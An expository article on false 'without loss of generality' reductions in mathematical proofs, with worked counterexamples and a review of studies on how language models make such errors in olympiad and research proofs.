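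But when a < b, the remainder is a itself, which is not less than a/2, so every discarded pair is a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 2. This mistake is easy to make in a proof about Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division, because swapping a and b changes the individual steps but not the final answer.

### Sign and parity

Suppose a model is trying to prove that if xy is positive, then x + y ≥ 2√(xy). It writes that x and y have the same sign, and then "WLOG, both are positive". For positive numbers, x + y − 2√(xy) is the square of √x − √y, so the inequality holds. The reduction discards the case where both are negative, and there the inequality fails. At x = y = −1, for example, the left side is −2 and the right side is 2.

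This step relies on changing both signs. Doing so turns every pair of negative numbers into a pair of positive ones, so coverage holds, and it leaves xy unchanged, so the hypothesis still holds. But it also changes the sign of x + y, so proving the conclusion for the positive pair doesn't prove it for the negative pair. The step therefore discards the case in which both numbers are negative. If the claim had |x + y| in place of x + y, the same step would be valid, because changing both signs leaves |x + y| unchanged.

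A similar example is the false claim that if mn is even, then m + 2n is even. An even product has at least one even factor, so the proof assumes "WLOG, m is even", which makes m + 2n a sum of two even numbers. This discards the case where m is odd and n is even, such as m = 1 and n = 2, where the product is even but m + 2n = 5.

Swapping m and n preserves the hypothesis, since mn = nm, but not the conclusion, since m + 2n becomes n + 2m. In the discarded case, m is odd and n is even, so m + 2n is always odd. In both examples, a fact about the hypothesis (the two numbers have the same sign, or one of them is even) suggests the symmetry, and the writer has to check the conclusion separately.

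### Normalisation

Scaling the variables can also justify an assumption such as a + b + c = 1. RI Math Core give the general condition. A polynomial P is homogeneous if

P(ka, kb, kc) = kᵈP(a, b, c),

where d is the degree of P, and an inequality is homogeneous if the difference of its two sides is. Choosing k = 1/(a + b + c) then makes the sum equal to 1.

The inequality a² + b² + c² ≤ a + b + c doesn't hold for all nonnegative a, b and c. At (2, 2, 2), the left side is 12 and the right side is 6. A proof that assumes "WLOG, a + b + c = 1" discards this case. Under that assumption, each variable is at most 1, so a² ≤ a, b² ≤ b and c² ≤ c, and adding these gives the inequality. Any triple except (0, 0, 0) can be scaled to sum to 1, but the inequality may not hold for the original triple because it isn't homogeneous. Dividing (2, 2, 2) by 6 gives a triple that satisfies the inequality, but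 multiplying by 6 again multiplies the left side by 36 and the right side by only 6.

The proof does establish that a² + b² + c² ≤ (a + b + c)². The extra factor of a + b + c on the right makes both sides quadratic, and it disappears when the sum is 1. The reduction discards every triple with a different sum, although the claim is true for some of them.

Conditions in the problem can also use up the freedom to scale. Chen takes a problem from the 2009 olympiad shortlist about positive numbers with

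a + b + c = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c,

for which one must prove that

1/(2a + b + c)² + 1/(a + 2b + c)² + 1/(a + b + 2c)² ≤ 3/16.

Doubling a, b and c doubles the left side of the condition and halves its right side, so the numbers can't be rescaled without violating it. Chen first multiplies 3/16 by (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)/(a + b + c), which equals 1 under the condition and makes the inequality homogeneous. He can then drop the condition and assume a + b + c = 3.

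A proof that skipped this step and assumed a + b + c = 3 would also have 1/a + 1/b + 1/c = 3. For positive numbers, the product of these two sums is at least 9, with equality only if all three numbers are equal. So the proof would cover only the triple (1, 1, 1), where both sides of the inequality are 3/16, and would discard every other triple.

The sign of k matters too, which is why Chen specifies that it is positive. For real numbers, a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ 3abc is homogeneous, and the left side minus the right side equals

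½(a + b + c)[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²].

If a proof of a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ 3abc assumes "WLOG, a + b + c = 1", the difference between the two sides is nonnegative. But the inequality fails at (−1, −1, 0), where the left side is −2 and the right side is 0. Scaling this triple to make its sum positive requires a negative factor k, and multiplying both sides by k³, which is also negative, reverses the inequality. The reduction discards triples with a negative sum, which may violate the inequality, and triples with sum zero, which cannot be scaled to sum to 1 but satisfy the inequality with equality.

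In an example in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model assumed y = z = 1 "without loss of generality", and an expert called this an unjustified narrowing of the domain. Scaling all the variables by the same factor can make y or z equal to 1, but it can make both equal to 1 only if y = z, so the assumption discards every case where y and z differ. The same assumption would seem to prove that (y + z)² ≤ 4yz for all positive y and z, because both sides equal 4 when y = z = 1. But the inequality is false when y = 1 and z = 2, since the left side is 9 and the right side is 8.

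Two normalisations are legitimate if the statement has two independent scalings. RI Math Core use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(a₁² + ... + aₙ²)(b₁² + ... + bₙ²) ≥ (a₁b₁ + ... + aₙbₙ)²,

which is homogeneous in the a's alone and in the b's alone. A proof may therefore assume that each sum of squares is 1. Since aᵢbᵢ ≤ ½(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), the sum of the products is then at most 1. The only sequences that this leaves out are those that consist entirely of zeros, and for them both sides are zero.

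### Coordinates and degrees of freedom

In geometry, the same counting shows how many points a proof can place at chosen coordinates without loss of generality. A triangle in the plane has six coordinates. A translation has two free parameters, a rotation one and a scaling one, so together they can fix four of the coordinates by putting A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). The third vertex, C = (p, q), has to stay general.

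Affine maps, which are linear maps followed by a translation, have six parameters in the plane. They can take any triangle to any other, so they can place all three vertices at chosen coordinates. They preserve straight lines and midpoints but can change distances and angles.

Suppose a proof contains the step "WLOG, the vertices are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1)". This step is sound if the theorem is that a triangle's three medians meet at a point. A median joins a vertex to the midpoint of the opposite side, and affine maps preserve lines and midpoints. The medians of this triangle meet at (1/3, 1/3), so the medians of every triangle meet at a point.

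The same assumption fails for altitudes, which are perpendicular to the sides. The special triangle has a right angle at (0, 0), so two of its altitudes are its legs, and all three altitudes meet at (0, 0). The proof would therefore show that the altitudes of every triangle meet at a vertex. In the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), however, they meet at (1, 1), inside the triangle. An affine map takes this triangle to the special one, so coverage holds, but the map doesn't preserve right angles, so transfer fails. The reduction discards every triangle that is not similar to the special one.

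The same proof would also appear to show that the altitudes meet in a single point, which is true. Fixing only two vertices gives a correct proof of this and takes little longer. With C = (p, q), the altitude from C is the line x = p. A point (p, y) on it lies on the altitude from A if

p(p − 1) + yq = 0.

The condition for the altitude from B is the same equation, so all three altitudes pass through (p, p(1 − p)/q). This point is a vertex only if p = 0, p = 1 or p(1 − p) = q², which are the cases where the triangle has a right angle at A, B or C respectively.

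Even an affine map has only six parameters, while a quadrilateral has eight coordinates, so the map can place three of the vertices but not the fourth. A proof that assumes "WLOG, the quadrilateral is a unit square" could therefore conclude that the diagonals of every convex quadrilateral bisect each other. This is false for the vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1), where the diagonals cross at (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint of only one of them. The assumption is safe for affine properties of parallelograms, since any parallelogram can be mapped to a unit square by an affine map.

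Counting parameters misses some mistakes because it ignores orientation. Once A and B are on the x-axis, "WLOG, C lies above the axis" needs a reflection. If the proof then shows that the path from A to B to C turns anticlockwise, it has discarded the triangles with C below the axis, where the path turns clockwise. In three dimensions, a rotation about the x-axis can bring C into the upper half of the plane, so no reflection is needed.

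In HOL Light, Harrison stores a separate theorem for each geometric concept, and each theorem covers the widest natural class of maps he could use. The table combines these theorems with his remarks about shears. It is about linear maps, which leave the origin fixed, and the examples in its last column are invented.

| Concept | Linear maps that preserve it | A linear map that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
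| Convex hull (the smallest convex set around some points) | All | None |
| Closed set | One-to-one maps | Projecting the curve xy = 1 onto the x-axis gives every number except 0, which is not a closed set |
| Open set | Maps that are one-to-one and onto | Placing a line in the plane turns an open interval into a segment, which is not open there |
| Collinearity and incidence | Rotations, reflections and shears | Projecting onto a line makes all points collinear |
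| Angle | Maps that preserve length | The shear from (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns the right angle between the axes into 45 degrees |
| Cross product | Rotations of three-dimensional space | A reflection in the plane z = 0 leaves the x and y directions alone but reverses their cross product's direction |

Scaling belongs in the table only for some concepts. It preserves angles and multiplies all distances by the same factor, so a theorem that compares distances may still hold after scaling. Harrison mentions scaling a point (0, a) to (0, 1) to remove one more variable, which works only if a is not zero.

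Harrison's formal theorem about the angles of a triangle allows two corners to coincide, because HOL Light defines any angle with a side of length zero as 90 degrees. If A = B and C is elsewhere, the angles are 90, 90 and 0 degrees, which still add up to 180. A proof that started by scaling AB to length 1 would leave this case out.

### Positions of points in a figure

Diagrams can introduce assumptions that no choice of coordinates justifies. A well-known false proof is meant to show that every triangle ABC has AB = AC. It uses the point O where the bisector of the angle at A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. The proof assumes that O lies inside the triangle, often only by drawing it there.

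1. O is on the bisector of the angle at A, so OF = OE and AF = AE.
2. O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC.
3. The right triangles OFB and OEC have two equal sides each, so FB = EC.
4. Adding up the parts gives AB = AF + FB = AE + EC = AC.

When AB and AC differ, every step except the last is correct, but O always lies outside the triangle and one of the feet lies beyond the end of its side. For example, if AB = 6 and AC = 4, then AF = AE = 5 and FB = EC = 1. F is between A and B, so AB = 5 + 1, but E is past C, so AC = 5 − 1. Coverage fails because moving, turning or scaling the triangle can't bring O inside it. The discarded case contains every triangle with AB ≠ AC, and therefore every possible counterexample.

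A proof that assumes "WLOG, the triangle is acute" has a similar gap. It can conclude that the centre of the circle through the three vertices lies inside the triangle, which is false for obtuse triangles. Relabeling the vertices can't make an obtuse triangle acute, but it can put the largest angle at A. The angles at B and C are then acute, so the altitude from A meets BC between B and C. If the theorem is symmetric in the three vertices, a proof may assume that the altitude falls there for every triangle.

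Rotating the figure can justify some assumptions about general position. Harrison gives the example of a proof that every polygon can be cut into triangles, which begins by choosing the axes so that no two vertices have the same y-coordinate. A polygon has finitely many vertices, so only finitely many rotations give two of them the same y-coordinate, and any other rotation works. But three points on a line stay on a line however the figure is rotated. Assuming "WLOG, no three of the points are collinear" would let a proof conclude that any four points determine six different lines, but four points on one line determine only that line.

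## Does a symmetric problem have a symmetric solution?

A symmetric problem can have solutions that are not symmetric. Yet proofs about maxima and minima often contain the step "by symmetry, the extremum occurs when all the variables are equal", which reduces a problem in several variables to a problem in one. As a WLOG reduction, its special case is the line a = b, or a = b = c with three variables. Renaming the variables cannot make unequal values equal, so the step leaves out every point off the line unless another argument covers those points.

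Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2026), in *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, asks for the smallest value of

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + (a − 3)² + (b − 3)²

over all real a and b. Swapping a and b leaves f unchanged. Setting a = b = x turns f into x⁴ − 12x + 19, which is smallest at x = ∛3, where it equals 19 − 9∛3, or about 6.0198. But f(1, 2) = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

Chen leaves it to the reader to prove that 6 is the minimum. Expanding the squares gives

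f(a, b) = 6 + (ab − 2)² + (a + b − 3)²,

so f is never less than 6, and it equals 6 only when ab = 2 and a + b = 3, which means at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Two equal numbers can't satisfy both conditions, because their sum would make each of them 3/2 and their product would then be 9/4. That is close to 2, which is why the wrong answer is only about 0.02 too high. A rough numerical check could easily miss the difference.

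This is the second most common error that Chen sees in applications to OTIS, his programme for olympiad students. He adds in a footnote that language models have made it in recent years with "rage-inducing frequency", although it was common before they became popular. This is one expert's impression, and he gives no counts and names no models. As a sanity check, he suggests that if the step were valid, everyone would cite it for every symmetric inequality.

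### When the derivatives are zero

In another version of the mistake, the student uses calculus first. Both partial derivatives of f are zero at a minimum, which gives

b(ab − 1) + a − 3 = 0 and a(ab − 1) + b − 3 = 0.

The student concludes that a = b because swapping a and b exchanges the two equations. But subtracting the second equation from the first gives (a − b)(2 − ab) = 0, so either a = b or ab = 2. The first case gives (∛3, ∛3), and the second gives the true minimisers, (1, 2) and (2, 1).

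Both partial derivatives are zero at (∛3, ∛3). A symmetric function has equal partial derivatives wherever its variables are equal, so a point on the line a = b that is stationary along the line is stationary in every direction. But a stationary point need not be a minimum. This one is the lowest point on the line, but it isn't a local minimum in the plane, because increasing a by a small t and decreasing b by t leaves a + b unchanged and lowers ab from about 2.08 towards 2, which decreases f.

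Physicists use a similar shortcut when they test whether a symmetric configuration is stationary by considering only symmetric changes to it. *The principle of symmetric criticality* (1979) gives an example in which the shortcut fails, and proves that it works under fairly general conditions. Even then, it shows only that the configuration is stationary.

### What symmetry does guarantee

The set of minimisers of a symmetric function is symmetric, because rearranging the coordinates of a minimiser gives a minimiser. So if there is only one, its coordinates must all be equal. In the physics forum thread *Optimum (min/max) of a symmetric function*, NaturePaper asked for a proof that an optimum always has equal coordinates, and the first reply gave this argument for a unique optimum. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that a minimiser exists or is unique, so a proof that uses this argument must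 first show both.

Hazewinkel (1985), in *Symmetry, Bifurcations and Pattern Formation*, considers the shortest road network joining four towns at the corners of a square. If the sides have length 2, the two diagonals have a total length of 4√2, or about 5.66. A shorter network has a central road that forks at each end towards two of the towns, with a total length of 2 + 2√3, or about 5.46. Turning this network by 90 degrees gives a second one of the same length. Each network has only some of the square's symmetries, although the two taken together have all of them.

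If f and its domain are both symmetric and convex, and f has a minimiser, then it has a symmetric minimiser. A function is convex if its value at the average of some points is never greater than the average of its values at those points. A domain is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points.

1. Take any point x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) of the domain, and let m be the mean of its coordinates.
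2. The average of all the rearrangements of x is (m, ..., m), which is also in the domain.
3. By symmetry, f has the same value at every rearrangement, so the average of these values is f(x).
4. By convexity, f(m, ..., m) ≤ f(x).

This makes "WLOG, all the variables are equal" a valid reduction for proving a lower bound on f. The allowed transformation is averaging, which takes every point onto the line, so coverage holds. Transfer holds because any lower bound for f(m, ..., m) is also a lower bound for f(x). The reduction also works for a cyclic function on a cyclic domain, since averaging the n rotations of x also gives (m, ..., m). For an upper bound, f must be concave, meaning −f is convex.

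Two of Hazewinkel's examples fit this argument. The sum of the squares of n numbers with a given mean is smallest when they are all equal, because the sum of squares is convex. Four positive numbers with product 16 have the smallest sum when each is 2. The condition on the product doesn't define a convex domain, but taking logarithms turns it into a condition on a sum and turns the function to minimise into a sum of exponentials, which is convex. Chen's function isn't convex, because it rises to 6.0625 at (3/2, 3/2), halfway between its two minimisers.

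### The Purkiss principle

In the mid-nineteenth century, Terquem and Purkiss independently noticed that many symmetric functions have their maximum or minimum where the variables are equal. Waterhouse named this the Purkiss principle in *Do symmetric problems have symmetric solutions?* (1983) and looked for conditions under which it is true. According to J. Mawhin's review, Waterhouse's theorem is about two symmetric functions f and g with continuous second derivatives near a point P = (r, ..., r). f has a local maximum or minimum at P among the points where g has the same value as at P, except in degenerate cases that Waterhouse describes. Waterhouse also extended the principle to other kinds of symmetry.

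The reason is easiest to see when the constraint fixes the sum of the variables. By symmetry, the second derivatives of f at P with respect to a single variable all have the same value, α, and the mixed second derivatives all have the same value, β. If a small move changes the variables by v₁, ..., vₙ and keeps their sum fixed, f has no first-order change, and its second-order change is

½(α − β)(v₁² + ... + vₙ²).

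So f has a local minimum at P if α > β and a local maximum if α < β. The case α = β is degenerate.

A proof also has to determine whether the symmetric point is a minimum or a maximum. For Chen's function at (x, x), α − β = 4 − 2x², which is negative at x = ∛3. That point is therefore a local maximum when a + b is fixed, but the problem asks for a minimum. In Hazewinkel's family (x² + y² − λ)², with x + y = 1 and x and y nonnegative, the type depends on λ. For λ up to 1/2, the minimum is at (1/2, 1/2). For λ = 5/8, the minimum is at (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), and (1/2, 1/2) is a local maximum.

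The word "local" causes most of the trouble, according to Hazewinkel, in *Symmetrie Problemen*. For example, with x + y = 2, the function xy(1 − xy) has a local minimum of 0 at (1, 1), but it equals −12 at (3, −1). The first counterexample to the general principle was Bunyakovsky's function

[x² + (y − 1)²][(x − 1)² + y²].

Its smallest value on the line x = y is 1/4, but it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

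These counterexamples all have degree four or more, and Hazewinkel credits Bunyakovsky with showing that the principle holds up to degree three. If a polynomial has a minimum at a point with unequal coordinates, swapping two of them gives a second minimum. Unless the polynomial is constant on the line through both points, it has a local maximum between them, so the line contains three stationary points, which is impossible for a cubic. This reasoning doesn't apply at the boundary of a domain. For nonnegative x and y with x + y = 2, the product xy has degree two, and its minimum is at (0, 2) and (2, 0).

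*A Note on Extrema of Linear Combinations of Elementary Symmetric Functions* (Kovačec, Kuhlmann and Riener, 2011) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of functions. The elementary symmetric polynomials of n variables are the sum of the variables, the sum of all products of two different variables, of three, and so on. If a linear combination of these polynomials has degree at least two and the sum of the variables is fixed, the only possible local extremum is the point where all the variables are equal.

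The proof treats the variables as the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients are, up to sign, the elementary symmetric polynomials. If the roots are all different, they stay real when the coefficients change slightly. The function is linear in these coefficients, so a small change in one direction raises it and the opposite change lowers it, which means the point can't be an extremum. A further argument rules out points where only some of the roots coincide.

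Even for this class, the symmetric point may not be an extremum. With x + y + z = 3, the function xy + yz + zx − xyz equals 2 + 2t³ at (1 + t, 1 + t, 1 − 2t), so it is higher than at (1, 1, 1) when t is positive and lower when t is negative.

Mathematicians have also published mistakes on this question. Kovačec and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof by Foregger that seemed to them impossible to fix. Foregger had also claimed that xyz − ½(xy + yz + zx), with the sum x + y + z fixed at 5/4, has an interior maximum at (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), which would contradict his own theorem. The claim is false because moving from there to (1/2 + t, 1/2 − t, 1/4) raises the function by t²/4.

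### A correct answer from an unsound step

One of the problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* is about five positive numbers with a + b + c + d + e = 5. The task is to find the smallest C such that

abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C

always holds. OpenAI's o4-mini argued that, because the cyclic shift from (a, b, c, d, e) to (b, c, d, e, a) leaves the expression unchanged, "any interior maximizer must have" five equal variables. Each variable is then 1, which gives C = 5. This is the correct answer, so a final-answer check would accept it, but an expert commented that the model had merely happened to guess correctly. Correct answers with faulty steps are common on this benchmark, and one of its model graders accepted a similar assumption in another solution.

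The argument has two gaps. An interior maximiser need not have equal variables, as Chen's example shows when one maximises −f. There may also be no interior maximiser, because the expression could be largest as some variables approach zero. The second gap is easy to close here. If e = 0, the expression becomes bc(a + d), which is at most (5/3)³, or about 4.63, and by rotation the same bound holds when any other variable is zero.

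The first gap is harder to close. The theorem of Kovačec and colleagues would close it for the sum of all ten products of three variables, but this expression contains only five of them. Averaging doesn't close it either, because the expression isn't concave on the whole domain.

The same argument gives a wrong answer for ab + bc + cd + de + ea. This expression has the same cyclic symmetry, and it equals 5 when all the variables are 1. But it equals 5.8 at (2.2, 2.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), where the variables also sum to 5.

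The reference solution to the original problem uses the cyclic symmetry correctly. It assumes WLOG that e is the smallest of the five numbers, which a rotation can arrange without changing the sum or the expression, and it leaves the other four unordered. It then rewrites the expression as

e(a + c)(b + d) + bc(a + d − e).

The next step uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that the product of nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal.

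1. The factors a + c and b + d add up to 5 − e, so their product is at most (5 − e)²/4.
2. The factors b, c and a + d − e add up to 5 − 2e, so their product is at most (5 − 2e)³/27.
3. The whole expression is therefore at most e(5 − e)²/4 + (5 − 2e)³/27, which equals 5 − 5(e − 1)²(e + 8)/108.

This is at most 5, with equality only if e = 1. Since e is the smallest of five numbers with sum 5, the others are then 1 as well. This proof derives the equal variables, whereas o4-mini assumed them.

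Step 2 depends on the reduction, because a + d − e might be negative if e were not the smallest. At (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 4), for instance, the bound in step 3 would be 0, although the expression is about 0.78.

The same reduction also gives the right constant for ab + bc + cd + de + ea. If e is the smallest, then ea ≤ ad, so the expression is at most (a + c + e)(b + d). These two factors sum to 5, so their product is at most 25/4. The expression approaches 25/4 as a and b approach 5/2 and the other three variables approach zero, so the smallest C is 25/4, not 5.

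## How often do language models make these errors?

No one seems to have measured how often language models, current or older, make false reductions. Chen's remark that they often assume that variables are equal is one expert's impression. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 evaluate model-written proofs in more detail, but they either mark each proof as right or wrong overall or sort its errors into broad classes, none of which is specific to WLOG steps.

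The error rate could mean either the share of proofs that contain a false WLOG reduction or the share of WLOG steps that are false. A model that writes "WLOG" in half its proofs and is nearly always right could have the same first rate as a model that rarely writes it and is usually wrong. Calculating the second rate requires counting valid WLOG steps too, which studies of errors skip.

### Right answers with faulty proofs

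The most relevant numbers come from IneqMath, the benchmark in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, because WLOG steps are common in proofs of inequalities. Olympiad medallists wrote its 200 test problems from scratch, so the problems are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The task in each problem is to find the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so the final answer can be checked. One language-model grader checks that answer, and four others each check for one kind of faulty step. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks.

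On average, the models answered 43.0% of the problems correctly, but only 5.0% of their solutions were correct overall. Grok 3 mini had the widest gap, falling from 71.5% to 6.0%. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. The best overall score was 21.0%, by o3.

Some of these scores are low because the reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly under this limit. Its overall accuracy was 43% on a sample of 40 problems used for another experiment, so the limit probably cut off most of its solutions in the main test. With more tokens, o3 levelled off at about 31% overall, while o1 stayed at 8.0% even with 40,000. Newer models have since replaced all 29 in the test, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

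The table gives the average share of solutions that failed each check on the steps.

| Faulty step | All problems | Best constant | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 85.0% | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Conclusion from a toy case | 59.7% | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| Numerical approximation | 26.9% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Wrong calculation | 6.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

A false reduction could fall into either of the first two classes, logical gaps (important claims with no justification) or toy cases (general conclusions drawn from a special case). In the benchmark's examples, the experts classified the same mistake both ways. They called it a toy case when a solution set a = b = c = t and minimised over t, but a logical gap when o4-mini claimed that cyclic symmetry forces five variables to be equal. The difference is that o4-mini gave a reason, though a wrong one.

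The logical-gap class also contains solutions in which the model claims that "a numerical check" confirms the answer but doesn't show the check. With a failure rate of 85%, false reductions could therefore appear in most solutions or in hardly any.

Human graders also find that models sometimes reach correct answers with incorrect proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 expert judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. On the problems with a final answer, also requiring a correct proof lowered o3's accuracy by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%.

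The judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect and added a short justification, but they did not classify the errors. These justifications are public, so they would be a good place to start counting WLOG errors. Searching only the proofs labelled incorrect would miss some, though, because the judges accepted any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and their instructions treated a missed edge case as a one-point error if it was easy to settle. A proof that assumes a > b and omits the case a = b could therefore be labelled correct.

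### Which class would a false reduction fall into?

The other four studies do classify errors. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), four experts graded 11 models on four attempts at each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. The graders labelled the first error in each solution as one of logic, assumption, creativity or algebra. Logic errors were the most common.

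Recording only the first error in a proof works fairly well for WLOG steps, because they tend to come early. But an unjustified claim of symmetry is both a leap in reasoning, which counts as a logic error, and an unproven assumption.

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort proof errors into ten classes. The class that seems to fit a discarded case is "wrong division", which means splitting a problem into cases that overlap or miss a possibility. They tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, and four other classes dominated: logical violations, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs.

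This doesn't show that models rarely discard cases. A proof that assumes a ≤ b ≤ c doesn't explicitly divide the problem into cases, so a grader might well label the error a hidden assumption. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could give one proof several labels. Human annotators compared its verdicts with their own on whether each proof in a sample was correct, but no one validated the labels.

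A study of somewhat newer models has the same difficulty. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5 34 tasks from robotics papers. Each task was to prove a limit on how far the cost of a route-planning algorithm's solution can exceed the optimum. Without hints, the best model succeeded on 26% of the tasks. The four models' failed proofs contained 160 unsupported inferences, 42 oversimplifications, 24 missing edge cases and 9 overgeneralisations. In another 56 instances, a proof addressed an irrelevant or narrower problem.

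A false reduction could be in any of these groups. One kind of oversimplification was treating a route-planning problem with extra constraints as the classical travelling salesman problem, which asks only for the shortest round trip. This would be a false reduction if the proof relied on the simpler problem being enough.

When the models also received the relevant lemmas and the correct bound, instances of solving an irrelevant or narrower problem fell from 56 to 9. Missing edge cases rose from 24 to 29 without a general reasoning template in the prompt and fell from 25 to 17 with one. So the hints kept the models on the right problem but did not clearly make the proofs cover more cases.

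Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) report the highest rate, from the smallest sample. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, they use "premise smuggling" to mean asserting a nontrivial claim as background knowledge, with no proof or citation, and they found it in all eight proofs they examined. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all eight, on three research questions that the researchers chose because earlier models had failed on them through smuggled premises or invented citations. The result shows that the error can be common on such questions, but it isn't an estimate of how often the error occurs elsewhere.

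Their automatic detector would probably miss most WLOG errors. It first searches for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", and then asks a model whether the claim needed a justification. Its list of phrases doesn't include "without loss of generality". The detector caught only four of the eight proofs even for the premises it was built to find. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold, without any telltale phrase.

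The next table shows where three of the errors from earlier sections would probably go under the published definitions. Other readers might place them differently.

| Study | "WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c" in a cyclic inequality | All variables equal "by symmetry" | "WLOG, a > b" when a = b is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| IneqMath | Logical gap | Logical gap or toy case | Logical gap |
| Petrov and colleagues | Logic or assumption | Logic or assumption | Logic or assumption |
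| Guo and colleagues | Hidden assumption or wrong division | Over generalization or hidden assumption | Boundary neglect |
| Yang and colleagues | Unsupported inference or inserted assumption | Overgeneralization or unsupported inference | Missing edge case |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Premise smuggling | Premise smuggling | Perhaps none |

Adding up the likely classes wouldn't help, because each also contains many errors that have nothing to do with symmetry.

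### Documented cases

The clearest example is the IneqMath solution that assumed y = z = 1 "without loss of generality". For x, y and z between 0 and 1, the problem asks for the smallest C such that

x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C

always holds. The assumption turns the left side into −x(1 − x)², which is never positive, so the model should have concluded that C = 0 is enough. Instead, it found a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, and answered C = 4/27.

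That happens to be the right answer. Swapping y and z leaves the left side unchanged, so a proof may assume y ≤ z. If x is not between y and z, the left side is at most zero. If x is between them, then x − y ≤ x and z − x ≤ 1 − x, so the left side is at most x²(1 − x). This bound is largest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/27, and the left side reaches that value when y = 0 and z = 1. Whenever y = z, the left side is −x(x − y)², which is never positive, so the false reduction discarded every point where the expression is positive.

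Dekoninck and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem from the shortlist for the 2000 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an acute triangle, the feet of the altitudes form one smaller triangle, and the points where the inscribed circle touches the sides form another. The task is to reflect the sides of the first small triangle in those of the second and show that the reflected lines meet on the inscribed circle.

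Grok 3 Mini's proof covered the equilateral case, where the two small triangles coincide, so the reflections change nothing and the claim holds. It then cited numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and used "the symmetry of the configuration" to conclude that the claim holds for every acute triangle. But the problem's symmetry only allows relabeling, moving or scaling the triangle. None of these can make any other acute triangle equilateral, so the proof leaves all of those cases out.

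In an example from Petrov and colleagues, a circle meets the line BC at X and Y, and the task is to prove that C is the midpoint of XY. The solution by o3-mini tacitly assumed, without claiming any symmetry, that C lies outside the circle. The midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle, so the solution covered only a case that the theorem rules out.

Another of their examples is the polynomial problem that Chen solves by reducing to n = k + 1. Claude 3.7 compared two divisors that differ in one root and considered the case where both have a zero coefficient in the same position. It derived a fact about that position, extended it to every position by "continuing this logic", and concluded that some divisor has no zero coefficients. The graders objected to the extension. The solution also omits the case where the two divisors have zero coefficients in different positions, which Chen's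 counting argument avoids.

Stronger models have made a related mistake in research mathematics. First Proof is a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own work whose answers were not public. According to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, who summarise the mathematicians' comments, one question was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. A model correctly showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, using a transformation to bring the area around each corner into a standard position. Each transformation is valid on its own, but the proof also needs them to agree where these areas overlap, and the model never checked this. Mohammed Abouzaid, who posed the question, noted that such a gap is especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

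Only the first of these five solutions is known to use the phrase "without loss of generality", so searching for it would miss some errors of this kind.

### Possible causes

The phrase "without loss of generality" is common in human proofs and usually justified. Writers tend to leave the symmetry for the reader to work out, as Kammar and Pretnar remark. A model trained on such proofs therefore gets many more examples of WLOG steps than explanations of why they are allowed. Models may also use the step because it shortens the argument. These explanations are plausible, but none of the six studies tests them.

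There is better evidence that models have a more general habit of applying results without checking their conditions. Yang and colleagues found that models often do this with lemmas given in the prompt, and most of the premises that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's detector missed were real theorems used outside their hypotheses. A WLOG step also applies a general principle with conditions, coverage and transfer, so one would expect the same habit to produce false reductions.

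Training on final answers may contribute to these errors. Petrov and colleagues saw models end proofs with a boxed final answer when none was called for, which they attribute to training that rewards such answers. They also note that generalising from small cases can work when only a number is needed. The solution with y = z = 1 and o4-mini's solution with five equal variables both reached the correct constant, so a reward based only on the answer would have reinforced them.

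Asking a model to be more careful has had little effect so far. Guo and colleagues told three models to review every step, to prove any nontrivial theorem they used, or both. At best, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 29.0% for Doubao 1.5, from 21.0% to 24.5% for o4-mini, and from 37.0% to 37.5% for DeepSeek-R1. On IneqMath, a round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 43% to 48%, a difference of about two problems out of 40. Neither experiment tested an instruction specifically about symmetry, which might do better.

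## How do human graders decide whether a claimed symmetry holds?

A grader who meets an unexplained "WLOG" first has to decide whether the reduction is valid. If it is, the grader must decide whether the writer should have justified it. If it isn't, the grader must judge how much of the proof is missing, since the discarded case may take one line to settle or may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

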